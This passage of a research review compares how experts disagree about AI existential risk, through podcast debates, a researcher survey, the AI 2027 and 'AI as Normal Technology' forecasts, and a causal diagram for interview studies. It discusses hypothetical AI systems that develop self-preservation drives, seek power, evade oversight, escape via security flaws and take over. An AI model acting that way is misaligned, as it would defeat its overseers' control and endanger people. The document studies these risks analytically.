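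### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun argued on the podcast in 2024 that AI will improve gradually, leaving time to make it safe, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can control an AI's behavior through its design. Yampolskiy argued that control is impossible, that no test can rule out deception, and that humanity would need to pause AI development but won't manage to. The revised study lists seven conflicts between them, including three root conflicts.

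The first version gave only one root, whether people can control advanced AI at all. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* shows that this conflict is narrower than it looks. LeCun agreed that large language models "are not controllable". He was confident in a different kind of AI, one that works out its answers by optimizing an objective with built-in guardrails, such as obeying humans. LeCun and Yampolskiy could therefore both accept that controllability depends on the type of AI, and disagree about whether the second type would work. AI has since advanced mainly through language models, which LeCun's argument for control does not cover.

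They also disagree about whether people could recover from a mistake. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible. LeCun expects some guardrails to fail and engineers to correct them, as they did over decades with jet engines, and finds it ridiculous that one small error would kill everyone. This is a disagreement about how causes combine, and it can have a huge effect on the total. Suppose developers release 100 advanced systems, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault. If one fault is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is

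1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a catastrophe also requires people to fail to correct the fault, and they fail once in a hundred times, the risk is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Adding a node for whether people correct a fault in time would turn this into a disagreement about a probability, as extra nodes do in the MTAIR diagrams.

A third conflict seems to be about whether more capable AI is more or less dangerous. Yampolskiy said that an AI's potential for harm grows with its capability, while LeCun said that better AI will be safer because engineers will design it to be more useful and controllable. These claims are compatible if capability increases the damage from a failure and better design makes failures rarer. Suppose a failure now has a 10% chance and would do 100 units of damage, for an expected harm of 10. If a failure of the next generation of AI would do 200 units, the expected harm falls to 8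 if the chance of failure is 4%, but rises to 12 if it is 6%. LeCun and Yampolskiy could accept both effects and disagree about which is stronger.

Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree more clearly about publishing AI systems for anyone to use. Yampolskiy compared this to distributing nuclear weapons. LeCun thought it was necessary, because he considered the concentration of power in a few companies a much bigger danger than anything else. Yampolskiy would say that open publication increases danger and LeCun that it reduces it, but they have different dangers in mind. Yampolskiy is worried about malicious users and LeCun about a few companies controlling what everyone reads. LeCun's main worry resembles one of the most common arguments on the pessimistic side of the study.

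LeCun spent much of his answer denying that intelligence makes a system want to dominate. The first version's reconstruction of Yampolskiy's argument doesn't include that link, so his conclusion there doesn't depend on this apparent structural disagreement, though he may well accept the link. LeCun also said that if some AI goes rogue, people can use good AI systems to stop it. The reconstruction of his argument omits this, so an expert may believe in a cause that the reconstruction leaves out.

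### Two catalogues of mechanisms

The revised study also groups the guests' arguments into mechanisms, each a short chain of causes. One catalogue has 38 optimistic mechanisms and the other has 32 pessimistic ones. Truong and colleagues matched the two catalogues by hand under five questions:

| Question | Most common optimistic mechanism | Most common pessimistic mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | Current methods offer no near-term path to superintelligence | Technology grows faster than people's ability to control it |
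| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control? | AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans | A misaligned superintelligence displaces humanity |
| Does the danger come from human misuse or from AI itself? | AI is a tool, so the danger comes from its users | A few governments or companies use AI to control everyone |
| Will AI protect humanity or succeed it? | AI solves other threats to survival | AI makes humans obsolete |
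| Is precaution premature or overdue? | Other threats deserve more attention | Complacency delays work on safety |

Guests on the same side often give different explanations. The most common pessimistic mechanism, misaligned superintelligence, appears in 14 arguments by 12 guests. Of the 70 mechanisms, 29 each appear in only one argument. One of these is that AI in sexual devices will make men unnecessary and so help technology take over. Each pair matches an optimist with a pessimist, so the pairs can't show how often two pessimists would reject each other's explanations.

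In the first version, Truong and colleagues saw one contrast behind all the causal disagreements about existential risk. Some guests treat AI as something people design, with motives and faults that engineers can control, while others think it emerges from a complicated process and can surprise its makers. Truong and colleagues consider this a difference between opposing worldviews and doubt that evidence can do much to settle some parts of it, such as whether the risk is inherent to advanced AI.

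A single causal model could also represent the contrast as a node for how far designers determine what an AI does, with arrows to whether they can align, predict and correct it. Two people who disagreed mainly about that node might then sound as though they had different worldviews.

### Which conflicts are structural

The table sorts eight of the study's examples into structural and parametric disagreements, a distinction the study's five types do not make. Most of the examples pair a mechanism from one catalogue with an opposing mechanism from the other, and the last comes from the comparison of Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

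| Optimistic argument | Pessimistic argument | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to preserve itself or dominate | An AI pursuing its own goals will often protect itself and gather resources | Whether a link exists |
| A mind clever enough to destroy the world could also reason about ethics | An AI can be vastly capable and still have goals with no place for humans | Whether intelligence improves goals |
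| AI has no will of its own, so the danger is human misuse | AI systems escape control and pursue their own objectives | Which nodes belong in the model |
| Rivalry keeps AI systems from dominating humans | Competition favors aggressive AI systems that displace humans | The sign of a link |
| Self-improving AI will keep meeting new bottlenecks | Self-improving AI will soon outpace its human overseers | How strong a feedback is |
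| An aligned superintelligence will not turn against people | A misaligned superintelligence will displace people | How likely alignment is |
| Machines will outlast humans and carry on their legacy | Machines will outlast humans, and the future will belong to them | Whether the outcome is good |
| Arguments for AI catastrophe contradict themselves | A capable AI could find security flaws, escape and improve itself | Whether the argument is sound |

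The first four disagreements are structural and the next two are parametric. These examples show the range of cases, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the 40.1% is structural.

The last two disagreements fit neither category. In the seventh, both sides expect much the same future but judge it differently. In the eighth, the models labeled the conflict causal, but Andreessen objected to the quality of the reasoning. Even if he accepted that an AI able to find security flaws could reach the internet, he could still think the whole case unscientific. His objection resembles the skeptical forecasters' distrust of long theoretical arguments.

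The labelling can also miss structural disagreements. In the first version, the models classed LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't lead to a desire for domination as a current fact, although the claim denies a causal link. Forecasts are ambiguous too, because a guest who predicts disaster without giving a reason may still have one. The 40.1% therefore probably includes some non-structural disagreements and leaves out some structural ones.

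Even the first example in the table is less clear-cut than it looks. One pessimistic guest agreed that self-preservation comes from evolution and isn't inevitable in AI, but argued that it is a risk because it depends on how people design the system. That guest and many optimists could agree that design affects whether an AI tries to preserve itself, and disagree only about whether designers will choose well.

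### Causes that people do not mention

Podcast guests choose what to mention, within the limits of the host's questions, so their silence about a cause is only weak evidence that they reject it.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" from a survey of AI researchers in more than 90 countries. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Only 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Because the question asked what worried researchers most, the results don't show that the remaining 97% rejected the possibility of an existential catastrophe.

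When asked directly, 77% of the AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That statement is much easier to accept than the claim that existential risk is one's greatest worry, and the two samples differ, so the figures don't contradict each other.

### What Field's experts knew

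Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Another 9%, at most about ten people, were AI safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the project. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

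Survey respondents said how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. The table shows the answers for the AI safety concepts, leaving out respondents who said they knew a little.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values | 33% | 47% |
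| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals would seek similar means | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

In the survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, which the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. Respondents were also unfamiliar with some terms from machine learning itself, as specialists often are with the terms of a neighboring field. For instance, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the standard idea of training a model to make as few errors as possible on its data.

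Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The answers suggested two views. One is that AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. The other is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so researchers should worry about catastrophe. This split resembles the contrast between AI that people design and AI that emerges.

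Each view is a set of statements that tend to go together, but the respondents don't divide neatly into two camps. Field counted two answers as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of respondents must also have combined the two views, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them.

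The average answers show where the professional groups differed most. On this scale, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
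| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups gave similar answers about whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but very different ones about whether people can turn the AI off. The averages are rough because so few safety researchers took part, but they suggest that many academics and engineers accept part of the worried experts' causal model and doubt a later step, as the superforecasters did when they reviewed Carlsmith's argument.

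The statements could also miss other causal models, because they were mostly about AI with goals of its own. In a free-text answer, one respondent called the idea that catastrophe would come from rogue AI the top misconception, and instead expected slow harms to build up, such as growing inequality and more military conflict caused by autonomous weapons. The respondent couldn't express that view by agreeing or disagreeing with the nine statements.

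### Whether someone can reject a concept they have never met

Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought AI would remain a tool without its own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

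These differences may instead arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field recruited most of the safety researchers from a program for people interested in the subject. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies, and found no clear change in their beliefs, though a short text is a weak test of what months of study might do. But unfamiliarity can't explain the views of Thorstad, who has studied instrumental convergence in detail and rejects the version that leads to catastrophe, or those of the skeptical forecasters, who kept their low estimates after eight weeks of debate.

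People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted the prediction but had at most heard of the term. They may have had other reasons for accepting it, such as believing that AI will copy these drives from human writing. If so, their causal diagram would share the node "AI seeks to preserve itself" with the safety researchers' diagram, but a different arrow would lead into it.

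If an expert has never considered whether different goals lead to similar means, they neither accept nor reject that link. Recording them as a skeptic would exaggerate structural disagreement, while leaving them out would make the field look more united than it is. An interviewer could describe the link without its technical name, ask whether it makes sense, and record "had not considered it" as a separate answer.

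Field's data can't show how many experts would accept the link between having goals and seeking power after thinking about it. Only about 20 respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and 29% of them, or about six people, still expected AI to be a tool without its own goals. Even those six may accept the link but doubt that anyone will build an AI with its own goals.

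## What the authors of two opposed AI forecasts jointly accept

Fridman's guests and Field's respondents each spoke only for themselves. In November 2025, two groups with opposed AI forecasts published a joint statement of what they agree on. Each group has also explained its own view at length, which helps show how far the agreement goes.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI takes over programming and then AI research. Within about a year, this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI has developed goals of its own, and the company must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company continues because it fears losing to China. The government and the army come to depend on the AI, which eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds an AI it can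 trust.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, compares AI to electricity and the internet. The two expect profound effects that arrive slowly, while people stay in control. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganization of work around the technology. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little at first. Owners took 40 years to work out that electricity allowed a completely different factory layout, and Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades for AI too.

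### Eleven points

The joint statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in *Asterisk* magazine. The table sorts the points by what they contribute to a causal model.

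| Point of agreement | Kind | What the two sides still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists | Link | How close to strong AGI this stops being true |
| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Conditional | Whether a laboratory could build it |
| 3. AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Nodes and forecast | How far high scores translate into useful work |
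| 4. In 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived | Forecast | How long the failures will last |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Forecast | How much more it will matter |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Node and link | Whether people can control AI without solving it |
| 7. Today's AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Whether later AI ever should |
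| 8. Developers should accept audits and publish more about safety | Policy | – |
| 9. Governments need more technical expertise | Policy | – |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Link and policy | – |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Conditional and policy | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion |

The shared forecasts and policies are weak evidence of a shared causal model, as are matching estimates of p(doom). Two people can both want audits, for example, one to catch an AI that is plotting against its makers and the other to catch ordinary faults.

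Both sides accept that when AI automates part of research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up only moderately. They also accept that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss, and that people shouldn't give a possibly misaligned system enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore include misalignment in their model of the danger, although they expect other safeguards to contain it.

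### Agreeing about a world that one side does not expect

The second point looks like Narayanan and Kapoor's most important concession. They think the result would not be normal if people developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years. Kapoor and colleagues define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and so can do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

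But they don't think anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They regard it as a property of a system together with its environment, and expect it to require a long feedback loop with the real world. They agree that their view would have "failed" if strong AGI arrived soon anyway, but they don't say which model would replace theirs. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they accept the later causal steps in *AI 2027*, from strong AGI to a loss of human control.

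The eleventh point is similar. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to produce an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold it back. They give a low probability to self-improvement leading to an explosion, but they do not rule it out. In a passage quoted in the joint statement, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

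### Speed, power and control

Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) described their framework as causal in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that the two forecasts represent "very different causal understandings" of how technology affects society, and warned that mixing them could produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. This directly supports the view that the disagreement is structural, but it comes from one side and describes whole worldviews. The evidence on individual causal links is more mixed.

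The clearest structural dispute is about speed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An AI that books travel has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures, which takes time, and few people want to be the test subjects. Similarly, medical treatments need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years however clever the researcher is.

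Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply the same reasoning to office work. They divide a job into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, and argue that AI mainly speeds up the middle part. In software, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, a project would still take two-thirds as long as before, so the work would go only

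1 / (2/3) = 1.5

times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the rest of the work would have to shrink by 85%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better capabilities alone won't achieve this. In their model, faster progress needs better AI and changes outside the laboratory, so the causes are conjunctive. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a sufficiently capable AI could do the deciding and delivering as well. They would draw an arrow from capability to the very bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as external.

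The two sides are closer on whether capability turns into power. *AI as Normal Technology* includes a causal diagram in which greater capability leads to greater power, which in turn leads to a loss of control. The essay argues that people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from becoming powerful, so they rely on alignment to make powerful AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AI from becoming powerful.

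Both sides describe a causal path from AI capability to power that runs through a human decision. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains much of its power because officials, under pressure from the race with China, give it more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor think laws and institutions can prevent such decisions. Both sides could accept a causal diagram with the node "people let AI run important institutions" and still disagree about how likely that is and how strongly competition encourages it.

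They disagree more deeply about what happens if people do hand over power. Narayanan argues that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were aligned. The *AI 2027* authors say in the joint statement that handing over important decisions may eventually make sense, once developers have rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan therefore sees the transfer of power as enough for a catastrophe, while they think it also requires a failure of alignment or control. Part of this difference is about what counts as a catastrophe, as it was when the superforecasters rated Carlsmith's last premise.

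The remaining dispute is whether control can keep up as AI improves. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control without alignment doesn't look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. In their original essay, they suggest methods from other industries, such as monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on a system's permissions. They also believe that human ability depends mostly on learning and tools, so better AI makes the people overseeing it more capable.

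Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that such controls help with weaker systems, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both sides could accept a causal model in which greater AI capability improves human oversight but also makes AI better at evading it. They disagree about which effect is stronger at high levels of capability. Their disagreement may also go beyond the model's parameters, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible on some definitions, in which case the level of capability that worries their opponents would never exist.

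### How the dates moved

The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates several times. When the scenario came out, the median forecasts for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By the time of the joint statement, they had moved later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and made Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hardly changed their dates.

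A much larger jump followed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

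In the update, every author now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term marks roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. So within a year of the joint statement, the two sides no longer agreed on its fourth point, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

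Most of this revision keeps the causal structure and changes the numbers. One of its methods runs the existing model of AI progress and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. A simpler method extends the recent trend without letting further automation speed it up, and still gives July or September 2027. So someone who doubts that automation will accelerate AI progress could still accept a 2027 date for this milestone. The feedback loop matters more for what happens afterwards.

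Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong parameters or wrong modeling explained their surprise but reached no strong conclusion, so the structure of their model may still need to change. Their analysis was quick and may contain errors. They give a familiar account of the danger, in which companies are not on track to align such an AI and using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely bad. They now see the problem as more urgent and call for a pause or a substantial slowdown across the industry.

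### Narayanan's new arrow

Narayanan has also revised his view of how close recursive self-improvement is. In 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to it. In his July 2026 keynote, he took seriously the possibility that companies would achieve it within a year, and said that it was achievable in the laboratory. He still denied that it would automatically lead to superintelligence or put everyone out of work. He said his framework was correct unless a discontinuity occurs, and that self-improvement could cause one.

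In a September note, Narayanan distinguished six stages that people tend to conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Reaching one stage does not guarantee the next. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He also suggested that AI could slow research by making everyone's ideas more alike, which would add a negative causal link from AI use to scientific progress.

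METR's estimate counts against a strong version of this doubt because it concerns overall progress, not how busy or productive researchers feel. If coding were a third of AI research, as it is of software work, instant coding would speed up research by a factor of only 1.5. A factor of 1.7 would then require AI to help with other parts of the work too. But METR's range is wide, and Narayanan argues that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

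In the note, Narayanan also says he thinks the human bottleneck keeps people in control as well as slowing things down. He thinks that control could be lost with "full" self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people in the loop, and he considers this a good target for regulation. He and Kokotajlo could now both include a causal link from fully automated AI research to a loss of human control. Much of the danger in Kokotajlo's model comes through superintelligence, whereas in Narayanan's, removing people from the process is dangerous even if superintelligence never arrives.

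### A disagreement over one number

Forecasters who expect later dates sometimes share a causal model with those who expect earlier ones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he thought.

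Erdil said their main disagreement was about the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of computing power, which better AI uses more efficiently. In this scenario, the feedback loop runs for a long time before it fizzles out and might pack ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

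Both men can describe the same loop, and whether it explodes may depend on a single number. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each new improvement is also 1.5 times as hard to find as the last, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and so on. However many there are, they all fit into

12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48

months. If each is three times as hard as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. In practice, the loop would reach physical limits, but a modest difference in this parameter can still separate an explosion from a fizzle.

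Patel noted that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that the world needs a serious plan in either case. But they disagree about policy. Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, whereas Erdil considers it too early to pause. They also disagree about how well AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about whether today's systems mostly seeming nice is good evidence about that. A better estimate of the feedback loop could bring their dates together without resolving this disagreement about how AI would treat people.

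## A reference model with its disputed parts marked

Erdil and Kokotajlo could trace much of their disagreement to the strength of one feedback loop, whereas Garfinkel and Thorstad doubt a link that Carlsmith's argument depends on. A reference model for interviews with the public has to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement, or it will present one side's causal beliefs as facts.

The table compares the cases at the five levels of agreement. It also records who supplied the structure, because people who all respond to the same list of steps can seem to agree more than they do. A dash means the case offers little or no direct evidence at that level.

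| Participants | Who supplied the structure | Nodes | Links | Signs | How causes combine | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 12 reviewers | Carlsmith, with room for objections | Six questioned a definition | Two doubted the link from misalignment to power-seeking | – | Three disagreed with him | Totals from 0.00002% to over 77% |
| Superforecasters, 21 at first | Carlsmith | Unclear what counts as a catastrophe | – | – | – | Close to Carlsmith's through the fourth step, then far lower |
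| 22 opposed forecasters | Organizers for the questions, participants for the debate | Both groups listed similar causes | Disputed whether AI would develop deadly goals | Groups leaned the same way on 28 of 37 questions | Only the concerned group argued that survival needs many things to go right | Medians of 20% and 0.12% |
| Builders of inclusive diagrams, including MTAIR | The builders, from other people's work | Rival views fit the same nodes | Many arrows show prediction, not causation | – | MTAIR considered rival versions but built one | Users choose |
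| Podcast guests | The guests | Definitions made up 4% of root disagreements | Causal claims made up 40.1% | Some opposed, as on rivalry between AI systems | Disputed whether one failure is enough | Hard to separate from causal claims |
| 111 survey respondents | Field | 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence | Similar views on AI's drives, different views on turning AI off | – | – | – |
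| Authors of two opposed forecasts | The authors | Shared definition of strong AGI | Disputed whether self-improvement leads to superintelligence | – | Disputed whether handing over power is enough for a catastrophe | Dates far apart |

People agreed most about the nodes, especially when someone else had supplied them. When people chose their own words, as the podcast guests studied by Truong and colleagues did, causal claims were the largest source of conflict. There is least evidence about signs and how causes combine. Only Rosenberg and colleagues counted the directions in which people would change their estimates, and in none of the cases was everyone asked whether a catastrophe needs all of its causes or only one.

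### Eleven nodes and seventeen links

The following diagram uses nodes that appear in several of the cases:

- Competition: companies and countries race to build better AI, for profit or power.
- Capable AI: AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable mental work is in wide use.
- Unintended goals: some AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
- Power-seeking: some AI systems try to gain power over people.
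- Misuse: people use AI to harm or control others.
- Handover: people let AI make important decisions, but could still reverse this.
- Rival AIs: several AI systems have similar amounts of power.
- Serious harm: AI contributes to many deaths or huge economic damage, short of the two outcomes below.
- Response: governments and companies adopt new rules and safeguards.
- Loss of control: humanity permanently loses its power over the future.
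- Mass death: most or all people die.

People can predict the two outcomes, loss of control and mass death, without agreeing on how bad they would be. This keeps disputes about values, such as the one over Carlsmith's last premise, out of the diagram.

Each link has one of four marks. "Accepted" means that no group in the cases rejected the link and at least one group described it in its own words. The other three marks mean that people disagree about the link's strength, its sign or its existence.

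| From | To | Effect | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Capable AI | Raises | Accepted |
| Capable AI | Misuse | Raises | Accepted |
| Misuse | Serious harm | Raises | Accepted |
| Unintended goals | Serious harm | Raises | Accepted |
| Capable AI | Capable AI (self-improvement) | Raises | Strength disputed |
| Competition | Handover | Raises | Strength disputed |
| Handover | Loss of control | Raises | Strength disputed |
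| Power-seeking | Serious harm | Raises | Strength disputed |
| Power-seeking | Loss of control | Raises | Strength disputed |
| Serious harm | Response | Raises | Strength disputed |
| Response | Loss of control | Lowers | Strength disputed |
| Misuse | Mass death | Raises | Strength disputed |
| Loss of control | Mass death | Raises | Strength disputed |
| Capable AI | Unintended goals | Raises or lowers | Sign disputed |
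| Rival AIs | Loss of control | Raises or lowers | Sign disputed |
| Unintended goals | Power-seeking | Raises, if the link exists | Existence disputed |
| Serious harm | Loss of control | Raises, if the link exists | Existence disputed |

The self-improvement link leads from a node back to itself, which a Bayesian network does not allow. Calculating with the diagram would require a separate "Capable AI" node for each year, with an arrow from each one to the next.

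### Why the links have these marks

The arrival of capable AI is the best-supported node. Both groups of forecasters gave it about a 90% chance by 2100, and one of the skeptics wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could in the long run automate most mental work, as machines have done with most physical work, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Their dispute with *AI 2027* is therefore largely about the date and what happens afterwards.

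Both sides of that statement also accept that competition leads to more capable AI. They say companies plan to automate AI research as fast as possible. Thorstad gave only a 20% chance that there would be strong incentives to build the particular systems Carlsmith describes, but didn't deny that incentives lead companies to build AI.

When asked what worried them most, AI researchers most often named malicious use, and many optimistic podcast guests think any danger comes from AI's users. The link from unintended goals to serious harm is accepted because it doesn't require an AI to seek power. Even Thorstad, who expects misalignment to be mild, accepts that training can produce the wrong goals, and a mildly misaligned system could still do great damage if people relied on it.

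The clearest disagreement about the strength of a link is over how AI would take power. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that trillion-dollar failures would grow into permanent disempowerment, and the superforecasters gave 5%. Both see how this could happen, so the link from power-seeking to loss of control stays in the diagram.

The self-improvement link is harder to classify. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, with results that make its critics' calculations irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove the outside bottlenecks. Both sides accept that AI can speed up AI research, so they dispute only the strength of this link. A diagram with a separate node for superintelligence would need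 a stronger mark on the link leading to it.

Forecasters seemed to disagree about whether warning shots raise or lower risk when they said how they would react to AI disasters. Most of that disagreement disappears if the model includes the response to a disaster as a separate node. Serious harm makes a response more likely, and a response makes loss of control less likely. Soares and Carlsmith could accept both links while disagreeing about how well governments would react. No forecaster in either group would have become more worried if the American government had adopted several of the proposed AI policies.

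Experts disagree about the effect of rival AIs. Aschenbrenner expected them to restrain a rogue AI, whereas Carlsmith thought they could still push humans aside together, and some podcast guests think competition favors the most aggressive systems. Experts also disagree about whether more capable AI is more likely to have unintended goals. Wallace expected understanding to come with capability, but Soares worried about haste.

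The link from unintended goals to power-seeking is the most important one whose existence people dispute. Soares, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith rely on something like it, Garfinkel and Thorstad doubt it, and many of Field's respondents had barely heard of the theory behind it. Asking more people would not resolve the dispute, because a majority opinion against the link would be poor evidence if it came from experts who had never considered it.

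The link from serious harm to loss of control is disputed because Carlsmith's argument can be read in two ways. His list puts a trillion dollars of damage before disempowerment, but the damage need not cause the disempowerment. Paying for all the damage would leave the AI that did it just as powerful. On this reading, power-seeking causes both the damage and the loss of control, and the damage is only a sign that things are going badly. But one of Field's respondents expected slow harms, such as inequality and military conflict, to build up into a catastrophe, and that view needs a direct link from serious harm to the outcome.

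The diagram also needs a note about how causes combine, which its arrows can't show. Narayanan and *AI 2027* disagree about whether handing over power is enough on its own to cause a catastrophe, and Aschenbrenner thinks a takeover needs further conditions. These views differ about which sets of causes are sufficient, even where they use the same links.

### From an interview to the diagram

*Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) recommends finishing most of the expert diagram before designing the interview, because the diagram determines which topics to cover. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) gives the opening request from an earlier study, "Tell me all about the issue of climate change". An interview about AI could begin the same way. Interviews usually take 30 to 90 minutes, and researchers often stop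 after 10 to 15 interviews because further ones produce few new ideas.

Coding means assigning each relevant statement in the transcript to a part of the diagram or to another category. In *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, a study of COVID-19, a researcher first used codes taken from the expert model, then created new ones for everything the model didn't cover. The researcher also listed the public's beliefs beside the experts' messages in a table.

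A code can also record how good a statement is. *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems* (Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues, 1999) lists the categories that researchers used for beliefs about radon that were not simply correct. The examples below are invented to show how the categories might apply to AI.

| Category | Meaning | Invented statement about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception | False | "There's no money in AI, so companies will stop building it" |
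| Peripheral | True but not very relevant | "Data centers are ugly" |
| Indiscriminate | True but imprecise | "AI is dangerous in the wrong hands" |
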